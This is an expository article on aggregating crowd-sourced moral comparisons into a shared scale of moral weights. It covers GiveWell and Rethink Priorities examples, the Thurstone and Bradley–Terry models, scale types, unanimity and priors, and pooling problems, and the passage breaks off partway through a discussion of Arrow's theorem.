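# Aggregating crowd-sourced value comparisons into a shared scale of moral weights

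## What a shared scale of moral weights is

A moral weight is a number that represents how much one outcome, or one being, counts relative to others on a common scale. Charities and foundations use moral weights to choose between programmes that do different kinds of good, such as saving lives and raising incomes, and some researchers use them to compare benefits to animals with benefits to people. One way to get these numbers is to ask many people questions such as "which of these two is worse?" or "how many times worse?", and then find the single set of numbers that best fits all the answers. The scale is shared in the sense that it is based on everyone's answers, though any given person may not agree with it.

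Anyone who divides a limited budget between different kinds of good uses moral weights, if only implicitly. A funder who pays for malaria medicine and turns down a cash-transfer programme has ranked the two. Writing the weights down as numbers lets other people dispute them.

### Weights for outcomes and weights for beings

GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donations to them, uses the term "moral weights" for the values it assigns to outcomes. It assigns a value of 1 to doubling one very poor person's consumption for one year, and values every other outcome as a multiple of that.

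Changing one weight can change which programme ranks first. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) very roughly estimates that a $10,000 donation could double the consumption of around 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot (a condition present from birth that causes pain and limits movement) in eight children, or prevent two children's deaths from malaria. If doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit, correcting one child's clubfoot as 30 and averting a child's death as 100, the options are worth 15, 240 and 200 units, so clubfoot treatment ranks first. If the weight of a child's death rises above 120, the malaria programme ranks first instead; at 134, it is worth 268 units. Both 100 and 134 are plausible weights, since GiveWell (2025) put a child's death at 100 after a survey in 2019 and now puts the death of a five-year-old at 134.

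Cash loses in both versions, and it would keep losing to the malaria programme unless the weight on a child's death fell below 7.5. So changing one weight by a third can matter a great deal for one pair of options and not at all for another. GiveWell's real decisions are more sensitive to the weights than this example suggests. It expects that doubling the weight on consumption would lift some income programmes above its funding bar.

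The other use of the term compares how much different beings count, such as a cow against a crow or a chicken against a person. Bob Fischer, who led this work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines a moral weight in *New Open Access Book*, very roughly, as the adjustment one ought to apply to the estimated impact of a programme for animals to make it comparable with a programme for humans. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* illustrates the arithmetic with invented figures. Suppose the distance between the best and the worst state a human can be in is 100 points and a chicken's is 10, running from −5 to +5. Moving a hen from a cage to an aviary might lift it from −2.5 to −1.25. Over a year, that gain of 1.25 points would equal 1.25% of a year of healthy human life, so moving 80 hens for a year would equal one such year. If the chicken's range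 were 1 point instead of 10, it would take 800 hens.

Rethink Priorities assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, so a chicken gets a lower weight only because it can have less welfare. Survey respondents may not share that assumption. Someone who says that a caged chicken matters less than an isolated parrot may mean that the chicken suffers less, that its suffering counts for less, or both.

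Both kinds of weight can affect the same grant decision. In a worked example, Rethink Priorities scored four charities under several sets of weights. One of the charities, Heifer International, gives farm animals and training to low-income families. It ranked third on GiveWell's weights, first when consumption counted ten times as much, and last when the experiences of farmed animals were given any weight.

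### Why people compare, and what kind of scale comes out

Most people have no unit in which to state a moral weight, so it is hard to ask them for the numbers directly, though that would be simpler. GiveWell did this with its own staff for some years, but they knew the models and had time to read the literature. Asking for a rating from 1 to 7 doesn't solve the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 6 to 7.

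For the experiment in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of nineteen offences and told them to underline the more serious offence in each. Each answer was a binary comparison, which records which of two items someone judges worse but not by how much. It was also a forced choice, because students who saw no difference still had to underline one, even if they guessed.

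A single comparison doesn't show how far apart two items are. Thurstone inferred distances from the proportion of people who gave each answer. If 90% of people call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B should be further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C. Statistical models specify exactly how to convert proportions into distances. They still assume that near-unanimity means a large gap, although people can also be unanimous about a small one.

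In a ratio comparison, people directly judge how many times better or worse one item is than another. A survey can put this as a series of choices. IDinsight, a research organisation that surveys aid recipients for GiveWell, has asked people to choose between saving one more child's life and giving cash to more families, and looked for the number of families at which they switch to cash. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents in Kenya said no number would make them switch, which is a clear answer but doesn't provide a ratio.

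What one may do with the resulting numbers depends on the type of scale. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing anything:

- An **ordinal scale** fixes order only, like the scale of mineral hardness. Any change that keeps the order is harmless.
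- An **interval scale** also fixes the relative size of differences, like degrees Celsius. One can multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit. The zero is a convention, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30.
- A **ratio scale** has a meaningful zero as well, like length. One can only multiply, and "twice as much" makes sense.

This sounds like a technicality until one tries to spend money with it. Take the $10,000 again, with a child's death at 134, and suppose that the weights came from an interval scale. Adding 50 to each of them is then a legitimate change:

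| What $10,000 does | Weight | Total | Weight plus 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles consumption for 15 people | 1 | 15 | 51 | 765 |
| Corrects clubfoot in 8 children | 30 | 240 | 80 | 640 |
| Prevents 2 children's deaths | 134 | 268 | 184 | 368 |

The ranking of the programmes reverses, although the order of the outcomes and the differences between them have not changed. Multiplying a weight by a number of people only works on a ratio scale, where zero means that nothing of value has happened. A funder can use an interval scale to compare the gaps between outcomes, but not to work out how many of one outcome are worth one of another.

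Scientists have long disagreed about whether people can judge ratios of something they feel. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure sensation, and ended without agreement. Its test case was a loudness scale built from listeners' judgements of how many times louder one tone was than another. Stevens thought this qualified as a ratio scale, within the limits of error. For moral weights, we can at least check whether a person's ratios are consistent. Someone who calls A three times as bad as B, and B twice as bad as C, should call A about six times as bad as C.

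### From answers to a scale

Projects that build a scale in this way differ a good deal in size and purpose, but they go through much the same steps.

1. **Choose the respondents, the items and the pairs.** A respondent is anyone whose comparisons enter the data. The number of possible pairs grows quickly: *n* items make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, so a hundred items make 4,950, far more than one person will sit through.
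2. **Collect the answers.** Wording matters even at this stage. Thurstone had to add a sheet of definitions after finding in trials that some students did not know what the offences were.
3. **Fit a scale.** This means finding the numbers that best reproduce the answers. From Thurstone's numbers one would expect 83% of the students to call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. The fit need not agree with every head-to-head vote: 56% of the students called homicide worse than rape, yet rape came out on top once the comparisons with all the other offences had entered the calculation.
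4. **Combine people.** An analyst can fit one scale to everyone's answers together, without regard to who gave them (a pooled fit), or fit a scale for each person or group and then take an average or a median. Thurstone pooled. He called this a weak point in his argument, because his theory described one person judging the same pair many times, and he had 266 people judging it once.
5. **Anchor the scale.** An anchor is an item or question with a fixed value, which gives the scale its zero and its unit. Thurstone put zero at vagrancy, the offence his students thought least serious. That was a convenience, and it means that nobody can read "twice as serious" off his scale.
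6. **Revise.** New answers come in, or people change their minds. GiveWell's staff weights sometimes moved substantially from one year to the next merely because the staff had changed.

*Why Moral Weights Have Two Types and How to Measure Them*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post by the pseudonymous Beyond Singularity, proposes deriving moral weights for AI systems by asking thousands of people which of two experiences is worse. Contributors would then review and adjust the weights over repeated rounds of community feedback.

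Three distortions are common in this kind of work, and they enter at different steps. Sampling bias enters at the start, when the people surveyed or the pairs they compare don't represent the population or list that the project meant to cover. In 2020 GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, and it acknowledges that they were not very diverse in race, gender, income or country of origin. They may be an adequate sample of large donors, but they can't stand in for the people whom the money affects, which is one reason GiveWell kept its other sources.

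Selection bias arises during data collection because people choose whether to answer and which items to answer. Thurstone's respondents skipped few questions, and no pair had more than five omissions. On an open website, all participants have chosen to take part, and those who find a question repugnant can skip it, so the answers come from people who did not mind being asked.

Majority bias is the tendency of a scale that pools people's answers to follow the more numerous side and ignore how much is at stake for the minority. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents think A is 1.1 times as bad as B, and the other 40 think B is twenty times as bad as A. Binary comparisons would rank A as worse, by 60 votes to 40. A larger or more representative sample would not help, since a perfect census would show the same split. Ratio comparisons do record the strength of feeling, but taking the median discards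 it. A geometric mean, which averages the multiples, would make B about three times as bad as A, but it would also give a lot of influence to anyone willing to write down a huge number. Rethink Priorities similarly notes that aid recipients who put an enormous value on saving lives have very little influence on a median and could have much more under other rules.

### What the numbers might measure

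Suppose a woman in rural Kenya says she would rather see a programme save one child than double the consumption of a hundred people. She may be reporting on welfare, based on her own experience of how poverty and bereavement affect people's lives. She may be stating a preference, meaning what she would choose, for whatever reason. Or she may be making a moral judgement about what the programme ought to do, regardless of what would be good for her. Her answer on the form is the same in all three cases. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual inputs into collective results, treats these as separate inputs; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists preferences, judgements and welfare.

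Adding up people's answers can count some interests twice. Economists have met this problem in surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect the environment. Nyborg (1996), in *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, argued that some respondents answer as consumers with their own interests, while others answer as if they were politicians deciding for society. A respondent who answers for the whole village has already counted her neighbours' interests, so adding her answer to theirs counts those interests again. Nyborg showed that when respondents take different roles, the total fails to measure changes in social welfare, even if everybody accepts that social welfare is a simple sum. GiveWell has a version of this problem with grief. Some people in its 2019 survey mentioned the emotional burden of losing a child when they favoured saving lives, and others did not, so an analyst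 who added a separate term for parents' grief would count it twice for some respondents and once for the rest.

Better instructions help to some extent. *An inquiry into the different perspectives that can be used* (Dolan, Olsen and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes six perspectives a health survey could ask people to adopt, and argues that the right one depends on normative considerations and the policy in question. That seems correct, so survey designers have to choose a perspective before they collect data.

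What the numbers stand for also determines what counts as a mistake. If they stand for welfare, one can check them against evidence about how people's lives go, or skip the trade-off questions and derive the weights from such evidence. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* does this, using measures of wellbeing to value doubled consumption and a young child's death. If the numbers stand for preferences, the natural check is what people do when the choice is real. If they stand for moral judgements, only argument can test them. On the welfare reading, the never-switchers, who chose saving a life over any amount of poverty relief, have exaggerated, since some amount of relieved poverty surely adds up to more than one life's worth of wellbeing. As a preference, their answer is unusual but not wrong. As a moral judgement, it may be a principle that they hold on reflection,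 though IDinsight could not tell whether it was that or a refusal to engage with the question.

One of the readings does not apply to animals. They cannot answer a survey, so the answers can only show what humans believe or feel about their welfare. For this reason, Rethink Priorities did not survey people. It asked when we *should* be indifferent between improving chickens' lives and saving a year of healthy human life, and noted that this is easily confused with when we *are* indifferent, a sociological question that a survey can answer. It reviewed evidence about the animals themselves, covering more than 90 traits across 11 farmed species.

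Thurstone set out to measure seriousness as his students judged it, and allowed that their judgement might be "quite wrong" by some other standard. Anyone who uses such a scale to decide what to do also has to explain why people's judgements should count. One can treat them as evidence about what is right, in which case the main worry is errors that everyone shares, which adding respondents will not remove. Or one can give them authority simply because people hold them, as an election does, in which case who gets to answer matters more than whether their answers are right.

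## How statistical models turn comparisons into numbers

A statistical model turns choices, such as a student underlining "forgery" rather than "libel", into numbers. The model is a set of assumptions about how hidden values lead to visible choices, and an analyst uses it to find the hidden values that make the recorded choices most likely. The two standard models come from Thurstone in 1927 and from Bradley and Terry in 1952. Both rely on people giving different answers to the same question, which limits what the numbers can mean.

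### Thurstone's model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone began with one person who compares the same two things many times, such as two samples of handwriting. The person won't always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that the impression each sample makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment.

Call the typical values S₁ and S₂, and suppose that each impression follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The difference between the two impressions then also follows a bell curve, centred on S₁ − S₂. The proportion of choices that go to the first item is the area of that curve above zero. Working back from the proportion to the distance gives Thurstone's law:

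S₁ − S₂ = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The term z is the proportion converted into standard deviations, so it is 0 for an even split, 0.84 for 80%, and 1.28 for 90%. The term r is the correlation between a judge's impressions of the two samples. It is positive when, for example, a generous mood makes the judge think better of both, and it may be negative when a fine sample makes the other look worse.

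In this form the law has too many unknowns to solve, because every pair could have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. If all pairs share a single correlation, five items are enough to solve the equations. The next case replaces one person judging many times with many people judging once. Thurstone thought this was safe for something like handwriting as long as the group was "not split in some curious way", a condition that often doesn't hold for moral questions. The simplest version, Case V, assumes that impressions of every item fluctuate independently and by the same amount, σ. The square root then becomes √2 × σ, so the distance is z times a constant. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but it is still used, including in the software that Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) present in *A practical guide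 and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*.

The assumption of equal fluctuation can distort the scale. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagined three samples, where B is 1.5 times as ambiguous as A, and C is 1.5 times as ambiguous as B. If B lies above A by A's standard deviation, and C lies above B by B's standard deviation, then 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B. Case V would therefore make the two gaps equal, although the second is 1.5 times as large.

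In his study of offences, Thurstone tried to correct for this by estimating a separate error for each offence. Forgery was more ambiguous than seduction, with an error of 0.61 against 0.44. If he had assumed equal errors, his prediction for that pair would have dropped from 83% to 76%, well below the actual figure. The items on a list of moral outcomes are also unlikely to be equally ambiguous, since the list may mix a broken leg, which most people can picture, with a year in a battery cage, which most can't.

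### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

probability of choosing A over B = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

and the odds of choosing A are *a* to *b*. An item of strength 4 beats an item of strength 1 four times out of five. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the formula in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it independently. Analysts usually work with the natural logarithm of the strength, which this section calls the score. The gap between two scores is then the logarithm of the odds.

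*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects arguments for choosing this formula over others. One argument assumes that odds should multiply along a chain. If the odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they should be 8 to 1 for A over C. This rule leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Another argument starts from Thurstone's fluctuating impressions. If they follow an extreme-value distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one, his reasoning leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model therefore share an account of how people choose and differ only in the distribution they assume for these fluctuations.

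### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of respondents judge A worse than B, and 70% judge B worse than C. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and 70 to 30, or 2.33. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two items on the scale is the natural log of the odds, so these gaps are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 2.33 = 0.85. Adding them before rounding gives a gap of 2.23 between A and C, which corresponds to odds of 9.33. About 90% of people should therefore judge A worse than C, even if nobody has compared those two.

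Thurstone's Case V uses z-scores instead. These are 0.84 for 80% and 0.52 for 70%, and they add up to 1.37, which corresponds to 91%.

| Model and unit | A over B | B over C | A over C | Predicted share for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, log of the odds | 1.39 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 90% |
| Thurstone, standard deviation of the difference | 0.84 | 0.52 | 1.37 | 91% |
| Thurstone, standard deviation of one item | 1.19 | 0.74 | 1.93 | 91% |
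| Thurstone, gap at 75% agreement = 1 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 2.03 | 91% |

The three Thurstone rows contain the same information in different units, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk use the units in the last row. Few surveys could detect the one-percentage-point difference between the models, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

Real answers rarely agree so neatly. Suppose that 100 people compare each pair, with the results above, but that only 85 judge A worse than C. No set of scores now fits all three results exactly, and the usual way to find a compromise is maximum likelihood. For any proposed strengths, the model gives a probability *p* of choosing A over B, *q* of choosing B over C, and *s* of choosing A over C. Multiplying the probabilities of all 300 answers gives the likelihood:

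L = *p*⁸⁰(1 − *p*)²⁰ × *q*⁷⁰(1 − *q*)³⁰ × *s*⁸⁵(1 − *s*)¹⁵

A computer adjusts the strengths until L stops rising. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that L has only one peak whenever a finite answer exists, so the starting point doesn't matter. The answer is easy to check, because at the peak each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 165 comparisons, B won 90 and C won 45, and strengths of about 7.1, 2.1 and 1 reproduce those totals. These strengths imply that 77% of respondents would choose A over B, 67% B over C and 88% A over C, while the actual shares were 80%, 70% and 85%.

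If everyone compares every pair, counting each item's wins ranks the items in the same order as the Bradley–Terry model. But when people see different pairs, an item can win often because it was compared only with weak alternatives, and the model corrects for that.

The correction assumes that all the items lie on a single scale. With 100 items there are 4,950 proportions, one for each pair, and the model derives them all from only 99 gaps between scores. This lets it predict the results for pairs that nobody compared, but it also means that the model fails when choices run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. According to Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, circles usually arise when items differ in more than one respect and different respects decide different comparisons. Comparisons among a death, a year of chronic pain and the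 loss of a family's income seem like good candidates for this.

### What the choices leave open

Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, and so the predicted proportions too. No amount of data can therefore determine where zero is. Analysts set it by convention, either by giving one item a score of zero or by making the scores add up to zero. This choice is harmless when ranking chess players, but it matters for moral weights because the scores are later summed. If a survey's mildest harm is set at zero, as Thurstone did with vagrancy, that harm adds nothing to any later sum.

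The unit is a convention too. In Thurstone's model, doubling both σ and every distance leaves each proportion the same. Setting σ to 1 makes the size of people's fluctuations the unit of length. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called his unit "frankly subjective". The Bradley–Terry formula has the same freedom, but it is less visible because the formula includes a fixed amount of noise. One unit of score is the gap at which 73% of people choose the stronger item.

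Some comparisons are missing from the data. Suppose a survey asks people to compare human illnesses with each other, and ways of housing hens with each other, but never an illness with a way of housing hens. Adding the same amount to every housing score would then leave all the model's predicted answers unchanged, so even a million responses would not show how hens compare with people.

In principle, one question comparing an item from each group fixes this, but every comparison between an illness and a hen's life then depends on the answers to that question. If 50 people answer it and split evenly, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±0.55, or a factor of 1.7 in strength either way. That error enters every such comparison, however precise the rest of the survey is. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) relates the size of the errors to how efficiently information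 spreads through the network of comparisons. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends analysing two groups of items separately when their relative strength is hard to judge.

In 1957 L. R. Ford proved that a Bradley–Terry model has a unique, finite fit only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. A survey with thousands of links between human illnesses and hens' conditions still fails this test if every respondent puts every human illness above every hen's condition.

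### Why the unit is disagreement

The table below converts agreement into distance. In the last column, the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions.

| Share choosing A over B | Bradley–Terry gap | Strength ratio | Thurstone gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 | 2.33 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

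If agreement on A over B rises from 80% to 99%, the Bradley–Terry gap between them more than triples, from 1.39 to 4.60. This can happen even if nobody thinks A matters more than before. The surveyors might have added clearer definitions, so that fewer people misread the question, or recruited people with more similar backgrounds. Either change reduces the noise in the answers, and because that noise is the scale's unit, every distance gets longer.

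Nearly everybody would call a headache that lasts 61 minutes worse than an identical one that lasts 60. If 99% do, the longer headache's strength is 99 times that of the shorter one, although hardly anyone would say that it matters even 2% more. A strength ratio of 9 likewise means that nine people chose A for each person who chose B, not that A is nine times as bad. The data also contain no right answer against which to count mistakes. *Three Psychophysical Laws* calls the proportions "merely proportions of similar judgments".

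The method has a reasonable defence. When people judge weights by hand, their errors come mostly from the limits of touch, so weights that people often confuse really are close. Something similar might hold for harms. If the noise is about equally large in every comparison, and people spot big differences more easily than small ones, then the gaps do track differences in felt seriousness. But this would yield an interval scale at best, and the strength ratios would still not be moral ratios. The model's fit cannot confirm the assumption either. Thurstone's scale closely predicted the students' choices, but a scale that measured only how easily people tell two offences apart would have predicted them just as well. With many respondents, some of the "noise" is also real disagreement about values, which clearer wording will not remove.

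### Unanimous answers

When everyone gives the same answer, the model cannot convert agreement into a distance. If 100 of 100 people choose A, a gap of 5 fits the data well, a gap of 10 fits slightly better, and a gap of 1,000 slightly better still, so no finite gap maximizes the likelihood.

Unanimous comparisons are not rare in moral surveys. Trynes (1993) asked 78 students and army personnel in New Zealand to compare ten crimes, from murder to using cannabis, in all 45 pairs. So many of the proportions were 0% or 100% that Trynes had to use a version of Case V designed for incomplete data.

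A unanimous result for one pair does little harm if other comparisons connect the two items. In an example from Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, thirty observers compared three items. The second beat the first 27 to 3, the third beat the second 23 to 7, and the third beat the first 30 to 0. Taken alone, the last result implies an infinite distance. But the odds in the other two pairs are 9 and 3.3, which multiply to about 30, so one would expect the third item to beat the first about 29 times in 30 anyway. The few dissenting votes in those two pairs keep the distance finite. When people compare crimes, then, the handful who answer against the majority, perhaps by mistake, determine the length of the scale.

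Near-unanimity also causes problems. When two of 100 people change their minds, the Bradley–Terry gap grows from 3.5 to 4.6 if the split moves from 97–3 to 99–1, but by only 0.08 if it moves from 50–50 to 52–48. In simulations, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that scaling became especially unreliable once more than 91% of people agreed on the order of neighbouring items. For wider ranges, they suggest asking people to compare differences instead, such as whether the step from A to B is bigger than the step from C to D.

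Discarding unanimous pairs makes the distances between scores too short, because those pairs are the furthest apart. Capping the distances also biases the result. Analysts usually use a prior instead, which is an assumption made in advance that extreme scores are unlikely. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues) proves that a bell-shaped prior always gives one finite set of scores. It also proves that a single new answer can move the scores only by a limited amount, which is useful on a website where people misclick.

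For unanimous pairs, however, the prior determines how far apart the two scores are. Take the 100 people who all chose A, and suppose there are no other items. With a bell-shaped prior of variance 1 on each score, their answers give a gap of about 3.9 and a strength ratio of 50. With a variance of 10, the same answers give a gap of about 5.8 and a ratio of 340. A prior is still better than an infinite score, but anyone who publishes such a scale should show how much it changes under a different prior.

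### Asking for ratios

A ratio comparison avoids much of this by asking for the size of the difference directly. Jonas Moss, a statistician, has set out a simple way to combine the answers. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, assumes that each stated ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by a random error:

stated ratio of *i* to *j* = (vᵢ / vⱼ) × error

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction and the multiplied error into an added one:

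ln(stated ratio) = βᵢ − βⱼ + σε

Here β is the logarithm of an item's value, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the typical size of the error. This is an ordinary linear regression. Fixing one item's value at 1 makes its β zero, and least squares then finds the other β's by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The questions still have to link all the items, as with binary comparisons, but one-sided answers are no longer a problem.

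Suppose a respondent says that A is 3 times as bad as B, B is 2 times as bad as C, and A is 12 times as bad as C. The first two answers imply that A is 6 times as bad as C, so the third answer is twice what it should be to match them. Least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly over the three answers, changing each by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. The fitted ratios are 3.8, 2.5 and 9.5, which are consistent because 3.8 × 2.5 = 9.5. The residuals are the differences between the stated and the fitted logarithms, and they would all be zero if the respondent had said 6 instead of 12. Here each is 0.23 in size, which gives an estimate of 0.4 for σ, or a typical error of a factor of 1.5.

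Unlike the binary models, this model measures a person's inconsistency, σ, separately from the values. If a thousand people all say that the 61-minute headache is 1.02 times as bad as the 60-minute one, the fitted ratio is 1.02, and their agreement narrows the error bars without increasing the ratio.

The error bars can still be very wide. For most of the six researchers whose valuations of academic work Moss reanalysed, σ was around 0.9, so a typical answer was off by a factor of about 2.5. For one researcher, the 95% interval for a famous paper ran from about 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference item. Much of that width came from a few outliers. Least squares is sensitive to outliers, so Moss recommends regression methods that give them less influence.

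Moss also advises respondents not to try to be consistent. The residuals are informative only if each answer is a fresh judgement. Someone who works out each new answer from earlier ones will have small residuals without knowing anything more about the items.

Logarithms cause a problem for moral weights in particular, because zero has no logarithm. A respondent who thinks that a hen's suffering doesn't matter at all, or that no number of cash transfers is worth a child's life, has given a clear answer that the model can't use. The analyst has to drop the answer or replace it with an invented large or small number, and the fitted weights can depend heavily on that choice.

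Graded answers, such as a slider that runs from "A is much worse" to "B is much worse", fall between the two kinds of question. The models of Fageot and colleagues can handle them, but the analyst must specify how people would answer when two items are equally good, and this assumption helps set the unit. A slider position can be read as a ratio only if the slider's labels define it as one.

### Supplying the missing scale

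Binary questions are easier to answer, but ratio questions measure how much more one item matters than another, so a survey can ask many binary questions and a few ratio questions. The binary answers determine the gaps between items except for one unknown multiplier, which reflects the amount of noise in the answers. A ratio answer for a single pair can supply that multiplier.

Suppose the respondents in the 80% and 70% example, asked directly, typically call A three times as bad as B. If the scores stand for logarithms of moral weights, the gap of 1.39 between A and B must represent a log ratio of ln 3, or 1.10, so each unit of score corresponds to 0.79 units of log weight. The gap between B and C then shrinks from 0.85 to 0.67, which makes B about twice as bad as C, and A about 5.9 times as bad as C. Mistaking ratios of strengths for moral ratios would instead give 4 for A to B, 2.3 for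 B to C and 9.3 for A to C.

This calculation assumes that the noise acts on ratios, so that people notice a doubling equally well among small harms and large ones. If the noise acts on plain differences instead, and B has a weight of 1 and A a weight of 3, the gap of 1.39 stands for a difference of 2 and the gap of 0.85 for a difference of 1.22. C then has a weight of −0.22, which counts it as good, whereas the ratio assumption made it half as bad as B from the same answers.

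A second ratio question, about B and C, would show which assumption is closer to the truth. So a survey should include several ratio questions, spread over the whole range of items, even though the arithmetic requires only one.

If the scores measure only the differences between outcomes, the scale needs two fixed points, or anchors, as a thermometer does. "Nothing happens" could have a weight of 0 and a child's death a weight of 100, just as health economists anchor their scales at full health and death. But almost everyone prefers "nothing happens" to any harm, so the comparisons that should fix the zero point are the most likely to be unanimous. Unanimous comparisons show which outcome is worse but give little information about how much worse it is.

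Putting quantities into binary questions avoids this problem. Researchers can ask whether one case of A is worse than two cases of B, then three, then five, until respondents split evenly. An even split means the gap between the two options is zero in any unit, so the noise doesn't affect the result, and the number of cases of B is the median respondent's ratio. IDinsight's questions follow this pattern, comparing one child's life with cash for increasing numbers of families. The method assumes that five cases are five times as bad as one, and it gives no ratio for respondents who never switch.

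### How many comparisons, and which ones

Linking *n* items takes at least *n* − 1 pairs, so ten items need only 9 of the 45 possible pairs. In simulations with five items, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that, for the same total number of answers, comparing only neighbours on the scale was about as accurate as comparing every pair and gave more stable results. However, this design requires knowing the rough order in advance. They also found that errors could be very large with fewer than 20 respondents.

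For a single pair with a nearly even split, 100 answers give a 95% interval of about ±0.4 on the Bradley–Terry gap, and 400 answers give about ±0.2. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. For long lists, comparing a small fraction of the pairs is enough. Fang and colleagues review proofs that, if the pairs are chosen at random, the necessary fraction is of the order of ln(*n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of items. For 1,000 items, that suggests a few thousand pairs out of 499,500, though the theory gives a rate of growth, not an exact number.

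Surveyors must also decide whether to allow the answer "no preference". In Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulations, allowing it and splitting those votes evenly made the results look more precise but made the estimated distances too short. They recommend forced choice unless the analyst models ties explicitly. For moral questions, there is a case for allowing "no preference", because a person who can't choose between two harms may be reporting a considered view.

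Choosing each new pair based on earlier answers can save a lot of work. The information in a binary answer is roughly *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of one of the two answers. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 when 99% would agree, so one evenly split question gives about as much information as 25 questions with that level of agreement. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested this idea on 100 simulated items. Its best method sorted items into bands, as in a chess tournament, and then picked the most informative pairs. This method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

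The saving may be smaller with real people. Every simulated item had one true value, so an even split always meant that two items were close in value. Among real respondents, an even split can also mean that two halves firmly disagree. An adaptive system would then keep asking the question that divides people, and further answers would only confirm the division. Adaptive methods also create a statistical problem, because the standard theory assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the items' strengths, and these methods violate that assumption by design.

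Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also judged each method by how strongly its scores correlated with the true values. Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the correlation. A method's scores could therefore correlate perfectly with the true values even if both the zero and the unit were wrong.

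## What happens to disagreement when answers are pooled

A pooled fit treats disagreement between respondents as error, which it sometimes is. But when respondents really want different things, the fitting procedure works as a voting rule, and voting rules have well-known faults. Much of the recent theory comes from research on chatbots, whose developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to people's choices between pairs of replies. Most of that theory applies to any list of items.

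### Error or conflict

Maximum likelihood works well when people are making noisy estimates of one truth. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that it works less well when people disagree because they have different values or priorities.

If a question has one right answer, adding respondents can help a great deal. The Condorcet jury theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. If 101 people answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Large groups can do well even when each person is barely better than chance. If each is right only 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 58% of the time, and in a group of 10,001 about 98%.

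Pooling makes answers less accurate when each person is right less than half the time. If each of the 101 respondents is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more people lowers that further. Respondents would split about 60 to 40 whether each was right 60% or 40% of the time, so an analyst needs some outside reason to think that people do better than chance on the question. The calculation also assumes that respondents form their opinions independently. If all 101 took their opinion of battery cages from the same documentary, the majority would be right only as often as the documentary.

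Now suppose every family has answered correctly about what it wants. A family that has lost a child wants the clinic, and a family that can't afford a roof wants the cash. A majority vote decides who gets their way, and we have to ask whether that is a fair compromise.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining rankings has every property one would want. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give the conditions. When there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no rule can satisfy all of these:

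- The shared ranking covers every pair of options.
- It never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the shared ranking.
- No single person dictates the result.
- The shared order of two options depends only on how people order those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

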